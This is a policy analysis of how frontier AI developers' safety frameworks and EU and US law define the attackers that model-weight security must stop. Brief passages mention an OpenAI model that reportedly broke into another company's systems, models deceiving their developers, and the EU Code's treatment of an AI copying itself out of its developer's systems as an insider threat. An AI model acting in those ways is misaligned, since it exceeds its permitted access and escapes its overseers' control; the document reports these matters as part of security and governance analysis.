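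| Critical | Give an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new CBRN threat, or fully automate AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | "the highest level of security safeguards" | None |

Microsoft's wording for high-risk models closely follows the title of RAND's OC3, "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", but replaces "cybercrime syndicates" with "most cybercrime groups". Most criminal hackers are not syndicates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 groups only send standard attacks to thousands of companies at once, while the other ten pick a target and keep attacking it. A developer that stopped all 90 and none of the ten would be protected against most cybercrime groups, but its security against outsiders would be no better than SL2.

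Two other parts of the framework suggest that Microsoft means more than this. The framework names insiders, whom SL2 leaves out. It also requires "advanced security red teaming" for high-risk models, with testers, from outside teams where appropriate, imitating attackers who are trying to steal the weights. RAND first lists advanced red-teaming at SL3, and there would be little reason to use it to imitate criminals who send the same email to everyone. SL3 is therefore the fairest reading, though the word "most" allows Microsoft to leave out some attackers.

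Microsoft is less convincing on insiders than its wording suggests. Its examples of security measures for high-risk models include letting only core research, safety and security teams access the weights of its most capable models. Like Meta's old access limit, this reduces the number of people who could steal a model, but the people in those teams are the insiders best placed to do it. The other examples are encryption, several layers of controls and red teaming. Microsoft doesn't mention approval by a second person, which OpenAI lists, but it may still require it, since its list contains only examples.

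In 2026 Microsoft began tracking two more dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it hasn't set capability thresholds for either. Until it does, neither danger can give a model a high rating or trigger Microsoft's promise about criminals and insiders. A model that had become good at deceiving its developers would get the baseline protection unless it was rated high for weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy.

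### The missing attacker at Microsoft's top level

For models at the critical level, Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" but doesn't name states as attackers. State services are the next attackers above OC3, and they would badly want a model that could automate AI research. "Highest" compares these safeguards only with Microsoft's others, so if Microsoft's best security stopped only criminal groups, Microsoft could use it for a critical model and keep its promise.

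Microsoft seems to have state attackers in mind, judging by the measures it expects to use. Its requirements for critical models "will likely include" physical limits on how much data can pass to the outside world from machines that hold the weights, and tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. RAND lists hardware limits of that kind at SL4, the level for ordinary state operations, and Google placed similar workstations at a comparable level in 2024. This is an inference from two examples that Microsoft describes only as likely.

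Microsoft says security practices need "further work and investment" before they can protect such advanced models. That's a fair reason to leave the list of measures open, but a weaker one for not naming the attacker they should stop, because a developer can choose a goal before it knows how to reach it. RAND did this with SL5. Microsoft may not want to promise something it can't yet deliver, but it could say that it aims to stop ordinary state operations and hasn't yet done so.

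Microsoft used the same sentence about further work and investment in February 2025 and February 2026, and doesn't report any progress in between. In 2024, RAND wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would take investments "starting today" and well beyond what developers seemed likely to make.

In 2026, Microsoft added that it uses RAND's levels "as a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" for "unreleased model weights and critical infrastructure". In the first version, it had only included RAND's report in a list of good practices. The new sentence could fill the gap at the critical level, but Microsoft doesn't say which RAND level applies to which rating. It isn't clear whether "benchmark" refers to RAND's lists of measures, which Google explicitly sets aside, or just means a point of reference. Microsoft doesn't list the addition in its change log, unless it falls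 under "other edits".

Two smaller developers do name states as the strongest attackers they aim to stop. Magic, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says its controls will make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". It bases them on RAND's recommendations and will introduce them when its models show dangerous abilities. Unlike Microsoft, Magic acknowledges that protection against states will come later, but it gives no date. G42 promises at its two highest levels to withstand concerted attempts at theft with state support. But it describes the two levels in almost the same words, except that level 3 also mentions "key algorithmic secrets" and level 4 doesn't, so it is hard to see what protection level 4 adds. Neither company offers evidence that it could stop a state.

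### Amazon and unauthorised access

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from February 2025 and still appears to be the current version. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year, but to update it only "as necessary". The framework has three Critical Capability Thresholds:

- expert-level instruction that lets a non-expert reliably make and use a CBRN weapon
- help that lets a moderately skilled hacker discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them
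- full automation of AI research and development, for models that pose severe risks

When a model reaches any of the three capability thresholds, Amazon will apply security measures "designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails". This commitment has only one tier, so Amazon promises the same security for a model that helps an amateur as for one that replaces AI researchers. Including guardrails is useful because an intruder who could switch off the filters on Amazon's own service would get much of what someone who stole the weights would get, without having to copy an enormous file.

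Amazon names no class of attacker in this promise, though it mentions several elsewhere. In an appendix on its general security, it refers to its record against "both external and internal threats" and describes background checks and monitoring for insiders. It says its analysts track dozens of groups of "advanced" attackers, a term that would normally include state hackers. Its threat teams are also developing ways to follow how such attackers try to get around the security of AI models. Amazon therefore watches both insiders and capable outsiders, but it never says which of them its defences should defeat.

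Amazon's framework describes security measures in more detail than xAI's or Microsoft's. Most of these measures belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, and readers can infer from how they work which attackers they would hinder.

| Measure | How it works | Whom it would mainly hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Custom hardware takes over the job of dividing a server among users and gives staff no way to log in to it | Cloud operators, and outsiders who take over an operator's account |
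| Encryption and the AWS Key Management Service | Model data stays encrypted in storage, and certified secure hardware guards the keys | Anyone who takes a disk or file without the key |
| Critical Permission Groups | Only listed engineers and researchers can reach model data, using a physical security token and a company-managed computer | Outsiders with a stolen password, and most employees |
| Two-person rules | A second person must approve every code change and some sensitive operations | An insider acting alone |
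| Access monitoring | Security staff investigate unusual patterns in what employees open | Insiders, if staff notice in time |
| MadPot | Decoy systems attract attackers so that Amazon can study their methods | Outsiders who attack many targets |

Amazon built much of this to protect its cloud customers from Amazon's own staff and from one another. When Amazon trains its own models, it is the customer, so Nitro can keep a data-centre technician away from the weights, but the researchers training the model have legitimate access. Whether one of them could copy the weights depends on the two-person rules, which Amazon applies to "more sensitive operations". Amazon doesn't say whether copying a model is one of these.

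Amazon also says it encrypts the "local, temporary copies of model data" used for experiments. If "local" means employees' own computers, this conflicts with RAND's SL2 list, which includes keeping weights on servers and off local devices. Amazon may only mean storage attached to the server where the experiment runs, but even then each extra copy gives a thief another place to look. But Amazon also says Nitro provides "confidential computing", which protects data while a machine is using it, and RAND first asks for something similar at SL4. Amazon's list, like OpenAI's, therefore contains practices from very different levels, so a reader can't infer a single class of attacker from it.

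Most of the list describes what Amazon already does for every model. Amazon calls these practices the baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is developing in time for models that reach its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't describe those approaches.

Amazon and Microsoft also rent computers to other AI developers, so a thief might look for those developers' weights in the same data centres. Amazon's framework covers only models that Amazon develops. Microsoft's covers its own models and outside models that it has retrained using more than a third of the original computing power. Other developers have to address this risk themselves. For example, in the policy that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* excerpted in December 2025, Anthropic committed to documenting how its models would meet its security criteria even in a partner's environment.

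### What would show each statement broken

If the organised criminal group stole a company's best model, posted the weights online and proved that it had done so, the public would have about the clearest evidence of failed security it could ever get. But the theft would contradict only one of the statements above.

| Statement | What would show it broken | Would the criminal group's theft be enough? |
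|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | One theft by a non-state actor, or a simulated one by a team with similar means | Yes |
| xAI, since June 2026 | No Security Goal, no yearly review, or a goal that leaves out a listed attacker | No |
| Microsoft, high risk | Evidence that criminal groups or insiders would usually succeed | No, though it would count against Microsoft |
| Microsoft, critical risk | A different Microsoft model with stronger safeguards | No |
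| Amazon | A model past a threshold without the additional measures | No |

xAI's old pledge was the easiest to prove false because it made a claim about results and allowed no exceptions. If its security was sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, no such theft could happen. In practice xAI would have had one way out. Investigators often can't establish who broke into a network, and if the thief remained unknown, nobody could rule out a state.

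Anyone who can see the Security Goal can easily check the new promise by looking at the date of the last review and the attackers covered. But the check would show only that xAI had written the right document, because a company could keep this promise even if criminals stole all its models.

Microsoft promises protection against "most" groups, so a single theft wouldn't prove that it had broken its promise, since the thief may have been one of the others. Suppose the promise means that a criminal group would succeed in no more than 20 percent of its attempts. If five groups each made one independent attempt with a 20 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so one theft would be unsurprising even if Microsoft had kept its promise. Repeated tests would give much stronger evidence. If red teams with a criminal group's skills, time and budget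 got the weights in four out of five independent attempts, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because four or more successes would occur less than 1 percent of the time if each attempt had a 20 percent chance.

Microsoft's red teams could produce this kind of evidence, since Microsoft requires them to imitate thieves. The company promises to publish a model's risk rating and information about relevant evaluations, with sensitive details removed, but doesn't mention the results of security tests. Outsiders need the rating to know whether Microsoft's promise about criminals and insiders applies. For critical models, even full test results wouldn't help much, because Microsoft has set no standard to judge them against.

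Almost no theft would show that Amazon had broken its main promise, because that promise concerns only what its security measures are designed to do. But its descriptions of individual measures are the most checkable statements in any of the three frameworks. Finding an unencrypted copy of the weights, or an employee outside the permission groups who could open a copy, would show that one of those descriptions was wrong. Amazon says outside reviewers have validated Nitro's design. Such a review can confirm that operators have no way in, but not how the rest of the company would fare against ten experienced criminals with several months to spend. Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety and security evaluations when it launches a model, though it doesn't say how much.

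All of these tests depend on someone finding out. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026). The uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards. An outsider could observe the traffic because the data left customers' own computers. Stolen weights would leave from a developer's servers, so if the thief kept them secret, only the developer would be in a position to notice. None of the three companies promises in its framework to tell the public about a theft.

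## Conditions that allow weaker security than a framework states

Google, OpenAI and Meta each have clauses that let them protect a model less than their frameworks otherwise state. Google may accept weaker security if similar models have the same level of security. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival releases an equally dangerous model with less protection, but it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could use such a clause to stop covering a class of attacker without rewriting its framework.

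### Google's alternatives to the recommended level

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google can accept the security of its weights on any of these grounds:

- The security has reached the recommended level.
- Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate.
- Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google gives one example of adequate security, which is that existing measures are at least as strong as those protecting other models of similar ability or risk. It could also rely on other grounds. Google doesn't say whether the other model has to belong to another company. It also doesn't say whether the comparison is with the best-protected similar model, the worst-protected one or something in between, so on the reading most favorable to Google, matching one poorly guarded model would be enough.

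A separate clause lets Google change the recommended level itself, for example if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied", since stronger security would then achieve little. Google sets no limit on how far the level can fall. A footnote extends the clause to the two AI research thresholds, so Google could also lower the SL3 and SL4 recommendations.

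"Publicly available" could mean that anyone can download the model or only that anyone can pay to use it. If anyone can download the weights, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing Google's equivalent. If a rival only sells access, its filters and monitoring still apply to customers, so someone who wants an unrestricted copy has to steal one. The rival's weak security makes the theft easier, but a thief might fail there and succeed at Google.

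The exception for open release applies at all five thresholds. In principle, Google could publish a model that can automate its own researchers' work, even though it recommends SL4 for such a model. It would first have to judge, with a safety case, that the remaining risk of external deployment is acceptable. That would be difficult because anyone could train away the model's safeguards. Some exception for open release is necessary, because a company can't publish weights and also keep them secret. But Google doesn't say which benefits would justify using the exception or how large they must be.

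Google also considers other companies' models when deciding whether its deployment safeguards against misuse are good enough. It doesn't list them among the considerations for AI research and misalignment, which makes sense because a rival's badly supervised model doesn't make Google's own model easier to control. For security, however, Google allows comparisons with other companies' models in both areas.

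At the highest research threshold, Google adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Read literally, this is an appeal to other developers and doesn't excuse Google from adopting SL4 on its own. A promise to adopt SL4 once its main competitors did the same would work better, because each of them would have a reason to agree, provided they could check one another's security. Google doesn't say what it would do if the others adopted SL4 or refused to.

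### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework applies when another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
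- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the rule in almost the same way but mentions only a rival's release of a model. The framework's wording is broader and could also cover a model that a rival has built but not released, though OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm what such a model can do.

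This rule lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival's release, but the release shouldn't lower a model's capability rating. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. A model that clearly outperforms those tools stays rated High, however many similar models have appeared since.

OpenAI also considers its rivals when its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The committee takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other developers protect similar models. None of the three conditions applies to this decision. The committee could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's model had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. The requirement for High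 security controls would still apply, but most of those controls are general enough to leave plenty of room for judgement.

### Whether OpenAI's rule covers security

Section 4.3 refers only to "safeguards", a word OpenAI uses in two ways. It often lists safeguards and security controls separately, as when it says it will halt development of Critical models until it has specified both. If the word has that meaning here, the rule would cover measures such as refusals and account monitoring but not the protection of weights. In the next section, however, OpenAI defines additional safeguards as "safety and security controls", and its table of thresholds lists security controls in a column headed "safeguard guidelines".

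The broader reading is more likely. The rule covers all three categories of capability, and security controls are the only measure in the table for a High model in AI self-improvement. If the rule excluded them, there would be little to adjust in that category. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and could settle the question with a few words.

Even on the broader reading, the rule would not always let OpenAI weaken the security of a model's weights. OpenAI may adjust safeguards only in the capability area where the rival has released its model, but a model's weights are a single set of files. Suppose a model is rated High in both cybersecurity and biology, and a rival has released a model that is equally good at hacking but weak in biology. OpenAI could relax its refusals on hacking questions but not the security of the weights, because the biology rating would still require the High controls.

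OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule about rivals' security. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" security measures and allocates resources according to risk. This wording gives the company considerable freedom without a formal exception. An adjustment under the Preparedness Framework wouldn't remove the measures the newer document describes, such as encryption and approval by more than one person.

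### Meta's limit of feasibility

In both versions of its framework, Meta promises to prevent the theft of critical-risk models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This limit doesn't depend on what rivals do. It also doesn't apply to high-risk models, so Meta's promise is more qualified for the more dangerous models.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework is most naturally read as limiting only the protections against hacking to what is feasible, while restricting access to a few experts unconditionally. Version 2 drops the access restriction and applies the feasibility limit to everything Meta promises for a critical model's weights.

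Meta's condition that security measures be technically feasible is reasonable, since RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. But its condition that they be commercially practicable allows Meta to reject a measure that works if it would hurt the business too much. For example, keeping a critical model on a completely isolated network would slow Meta's researchers and make the model hard to offer to customers. Meta gives no figure or test for when a measure becomes commercially impracticable. It could make the same allowance more clearly by naming the attackers that aren't yet commercially practicable to stop.

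Under version 1.1, other companies' models could also affect Meta's risk ratings. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario wouldn't occur without that model. If a rival's model could give the same help, Meta's model arguably didn't meet this test, so Meta could rate it lower and promise less security. Meta also considered the safeguards on existing models of the same class when it chose safeguards for its own.

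In version 2 of its framework, Meta mostly stopped treating its own model as less risky because a rival's model could do the same harm. A model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not another model could too. Meta also asks whether an outcome would be possible without general-purpose AI, and in most of its cyber scenarios it compares the cost of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But unique contribution is still one of the ways a model can become critical.

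xAI, Microsoft and Amazon would seldom need an exception to reduce their security, because their promises are loose enough to keep with weaker defences.

### A cyber model that arrives after a weaker rival

Google's and OpenAI's frameworks would treat the following case differently. A developer finds that its new model has crossed a cyber threshold, either Google's Critical Capability Level or OpenAI's High. The developer's security is at SL2, and improving it would be expensive. A rival already sells access to an equally capable model and protects its weights only at SL1.

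| Question | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What applies without an exception? | Level 2+ | The High security controls, with no RAND level |
| What must the company establish? | That its security is adequate, for instance because it matches that of similar models | That the rival's model is High and lacks comparable safeguards, and that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk |
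| How low may security go? | No stated minimum. Matching the rival could be enough | Above the rival's level |
| Who decides? | Google, without naming the body that judges security | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision |
| Must it tell the public? | No | Yes |

Google could keep its security at SL2 and proceed, since SL2 exceeds what the rival has. It would then lack the extra measures of level 2+ against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, so those attackers would face weaker defenses than Google recommends. The lone hacker would still probably fail. Google could even treat SL1 as adequate, though it says its security may often exceed its recommendations.

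OpenAI would have more to do, because it would have to "rigorously confirm" that the rival's security was weaker. It could test the rival's refusals through an ordinary account, but not the security of its weights, and companies rarely publish enough for an outsider to judge that security. Unless the rival had published its weights or suffered a known theft, OpenAI would struggle to confirm the weakness. If it couldn't, it would have to keep the High controls.

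Readers would have similar difficulty checking that OpenAI's reduced security was still "more protective" than the rival's when neither company publishes how much protection it has. Stein-Perlman objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could share convincing evidence, such as outside tests of both companies' defences, but the rival would have to cooperate.

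Weaker security would be easier to justify under either framework if the rival had published its weights. Any security would exceed the rival's, and stealing the developer's model would give most attackers little that they couldn't download. OpenAI's rule would still apply if its model were Critical, as Astra is in cybersecurity, but version 2 sets no security standard for Critical models, so readers couldn't tell what OpenAI had lowered.

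### The weakest company

The argument for these clauses is that a thief can choose which company to steal from. If several companies have equally capable models, strong security at one does little to protect the public while another's model is easy to steal. Google makes this point when it writes that its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

A small calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group attacks a careful company and a careless rival, and that the attempts are independent. The group has a 60 percent chance of success at the rival. At the careful company it has a 10 percent chance, which would rise to 50 percent if that company relaxed its security. The chance that the group gets at least one copy would then rise from 64 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) to 80 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). In general, relaxing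 security from a theft probability of *a* to one of *b* adds

(*b* − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the chance that the group gets an equal model from the rival. If the rival were as careful as the first company, with *r* at 10 percent, relaxing would add 36 percentage points instead of 16. If the rival had published its weights, *r* would be 1 and relaxing would add nothing.

A rival's carelessness therefore reduces the value of good security but doesn't eliminate it unless the weights are already available. A company that took OpenAI's condition about overall risk seriously could hardly call a 16-point increase insignificant. The condition should permit much weaker protection of weights mainly when an equivalent model is already free to download or very easy to steal. Google uses the same reasoning about marginal benefit, but as an example of when it might lower a security level, so the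 reasoning doesn't limit Google the way the condition limits OpenAI.

The reply to this argument is that every company could reason the same way until they all have the security of the weakest. Suppose the example has a second careful company, also with a 10 percent chance of theft. The group then has about a 68 percent chance of getting at least one copy. If one careful company relaxes its security, the chance rises to 82 percent, and if the other follows, it rises to 90 percent. The last company to relax has the best excuse, because the others have already made a theft so likely that it adds only 8 points. Together, the two companies have added more than 22 points.

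OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition helps, but less than it may seem to, because OpenAI could still lower its security until it was only slightly better than that of the developer with the weakest security. Google could match that developer. Neither clause lets a company cite a rival to justify going below everyone else, but the least careful developer sets the minimum, and a new developer with even weaker security could lower it.

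OpenAI's condition also has an advantage over time, because if the rival improved its security, OpenAI would have to improve its own to stay ahead. Google doesn't say that it would raise a security level again after lowering it. Both companies could weaken the race further by comparing the effect of lower security with a fixed baseline, such as the protection developers had promised before any of them relaxed theirs. OpenAI already measures capabilities against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

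Companies sometimes add safeguards without waiting for their rivals. Constantin reports that in 2026 OpenAI began requiring new monitoring, using about 20 percent more computing, for its most capable training runs. The monitoring is meant to detect dangerous behaviour by models, not theft. OpenAI introduced it after its own model broke into another company's systems, and didn't make the requirement depend on what other companies did. The considerable expense also shows why a company might later be tempted to use a clause that allows weaker security when rivals are less careful.

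### What a company must disclose

Whether anyone could notice such a race depends on what companies reveal when they use these clauses.

| Clause | Disclosure it requires |
|---|---|
| Google judges lower security adequate, or makes an exception for open release | None specific to the decision |
| Google lowers a recommended level | None specific to the decision, though a new version of the framework could show the change |
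| OpenAI adjusts safeguards because of a rival | A public acknowledgement, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective |
| OpenAI considers rivals when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient | No acknowledgement of the comparison. OpenAI publishes information about the safeguards of models beyond High, which it may redact |
| Meta relies on the limit of feasibility | No statement that it did so. Meta's reports on released models include an overview of weight security |

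Under its general disclosure rule, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But if Google has judged weaker security adequate, it has also judged the remaining risk acceptable, so it would probably not consider that risk unmitigated. The decision to accept weaker security is the one that most needs outside scrutiny, yet it could fall outside this rule. Google reviews its adherence to the framework at least once a year, but it doesn't promise to publish the findings.

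OpenAI's requirement is much stronger, but the framework doesn't specify when the acknowledgement must appear, how detailed it must be or who receives the supporting information. OpenAI must publish any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the justification for it, within 30 days. It could set a similar deadline for adjustments under section 4.3.

Meta may redact its preparedness reports to protect trade secrets, but promises to explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Models that it never releases are a larger gap, because Meta publishes these reports in connection with a closed or open release. It may keep critical models inside the company, and it promises to secure those models only as far as is feasible. For internal use, Meta promises regular risk assessments and will give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It could therefore decide that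 protecting a critical model against a state was commercially impracticable, keep the model for its own researchers, and never tell the public.

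## How European and state law shaped what frameworks say about attackers

Developers now write about security partly for regulators. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to name the attackers their security should stop, and its minimum list closely matches RAND's OC3. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights from "internal or external parties" of any capability. Five of the six developers have signed the relevant part of the EU Code, but they don't have to publish their lists of attackers. OpenAI says it designed its 2026 governance document to meet both sets of rules. The law's influence on the other companies is mostly inferred from the wording and dates of their frameworks.

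### The security goal in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

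Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the security commitment. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal has to include:

- non-state external threats, meaning operations comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target
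- insider threats, meaning hostile operations by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks
- "other expected threat actors", which the Code doesn't define

The first entry is RAND's description of an OC3 criminal group, with euros in place of dollars. OC3 also includes insiders, but signatories to the Code must name them separately.

The final Code omits RAND's SL3 and cites RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance. Before launching a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how it meets its security goal, including how far its security aligns with international standards or guidance such as RAND's.

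The Code therefore uses SL3's attackers but not its standard of success. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" these attackers, while a Security Goal lists the attackers that the measures are "intended to protect against". Signatories must also obtain assurance that they meet the goal and keep the risk from theft acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how often the defences should succeed. A company whose defences were meant to stop the criminal group but failed half the time could still argue that it had complied.

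The Code doesn't name states either. A signatory has to include them if they are "expected", given what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. Google has written that models good at hacking "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", so a regulator could reasonably conclude that Google expects such attackers and must list them. Google could answer that being interested in a model isn't the same as trying to steal it. That distinction is weak, because RAND lists Google among the companies that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Google could also argue that better cyber-defence makes the remaining risk acceptable, but this seems more relevant to how much protection it needs than to which attackers it must list.

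### The measures and the exemption

An appendix to the Code lists measures for meeting the goal, several of which would obstruct the criminal group in the earlier example, whose last step was to find a poorly guarded copy of the weights. A signatory keeps a register of every device and location that stores weights, and receives alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. It encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys on dedicated security chips. It also limits how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights.

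Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The list includes background checks, periodic tests of employees' integrity, and limits on how many people have less protected access to the weights. It doesn't include approval by a second person, which would do a great deal to stop an engineer acting alone.

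The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google's clause on lowering its recommended levels, which refers to "publicly available" models and could include those that a rival only rents out. Under the Code, a rival's poor security doesn't exempt a developer unless the rival has published its model's weights. But every strong open model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, can exempt weaker closed models. The Code doesn't explain how to compare a model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at biology.

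### What regulators see and the public may not

A signatory must give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and describe its Security Goal in its report on each model. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove material that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

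The Code doesn't specifically require companies to publish even the class of attacker they plan for. A company could therefore tell the AI Office that it plans for attacks by criminal groups and states, but tell the public only that it takes security seriously.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it approaches cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

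The phrase "internal or external parties" covers everyone from a hobbyist to an intelligence service. The law requires a company to describe its approach but sets no minimum level of security, so a company with a weak policy could comply by describing it accurately.

But SB 53 also requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. This gives a promise about attackers more weight, but may discourage companies from making one. A lawyer would worry much more about a claim that security is "sufficient to prevent" theft by a non-state actor, as xAI once claimed, than about a promise to maintain appropriate controls. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company with good test results could still publish a precise claim, but one without them has an incentive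 to be vague.

SB 53 does little to reveal thefts of model weights. Stealing weights, or accessing them without authorisation, counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state stole a model and kept it secret, the developer might have nothing to report. Developers must report qualifying incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

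California law narrows one gap in Meta's framework, in which the company promises authorities a summary of risks from internal use "as appropriate". The law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and don't have to discuss theft.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds nothing on attackers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York copied its framework requirements from California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same duty to secure unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. New York goes further on enforcement. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration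 Portal* (2026), it requires developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Rule | Attackers it names | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders of a stated size, insiders including AI models, and "other expected threat actors" | In use, with enforcement of the AI Act's duties possible since August |
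| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Follows California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, dates the European duties for new models from August 2, 2025 and the Commission's enforcement from August 2, 2026. New York has opened its registration portal, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law. Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the White House's minimum standards for developers' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will address attackers.

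### OpenAI's copy of the Code's headings

Legal influence is clearest in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI says is both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU Code. Its four rows of security measures follow four of the five headings in the Code's appendix, in the same order.

| Heading in the Code | Heading in OpenAI's document | Measures in the Code that OpenAI's row doesn't mention |
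|---|---|---|
| Protection of unreleased model parameters | Protection of unreleased model weights | A register of every copy, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters | The same | Security reviews of the software that can reach the weights |
| Insider threats | The same | Checks for tampering with training data |
| Security assurance | The same | Tests of employees' integrity |

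OpenAI changed "parameters" to "weights" in the first heading but kept "parameters" in the second, which looks like incomplete editing of a borrowed list. OpenAI's table has no row for the Code's remaining heading, on general security, though OpenAI mentions network and device controls in the paragraphs before the table. OpenAI also lists approval by more than one party, which isn't in the Code's appendix. Its list gives only examples, so OpenAI may also use the missing measures.

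OpenAI puts sandboxes for its models in the row on insiders because it borrowed the measure from the Code. The Code counts an AI model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat, and lists sandboxes as a defence against it. OpenAI left out that definition, so it is hard to see why sandboxes are in that row.

OpenAI's public summary includes the Code's list of defences but also leaves out the attackers they should stop. Under the Code, signatories implement "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal". OpenAI writes that it implements "appropriate security mitigations to meet the goals described above", but those goals are only to protect its assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". If OpenAI is following the Code, it has a Security Goal that names at least insiders and non-state outsiders with about the resources of the criminal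 group. It may well have given that goal to the AI Office in the fuller framework.

### Google's changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google's case rests on inference, since it doesn't explain why it raised its recommendation for three misuse thresholds from SL2 to Security Level 2+.

| Subject | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Closest legal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Outside the attackers that SL2 should stop | Additional measures at 2+ | "Insider threats" in the Code |
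| Non-state attackers | Professional opportunists, under SL2 | Additional measures against well-resourced ones at 2+ | "Non-state external threats" in the Code |
| Altering a model | Not in the reasons for the CBRN level | "unauthorized modification" added beside theft and leaks | "unauthorized modification or transfer" in SB 53 |

Google added the two kinds of attacker that the Code requires every signatory to name: insiders and groups of ten professionals. Under version 3.0, Google would have had to tell the AI Office that it planned for both while publicly recommending a level that RAND designed for neither. Level 2+ removes most of that conflict. It also resembles a Security Goal in form, because Google describes measures designed to address certain attackers but doesn't state how likely the measures are to work.

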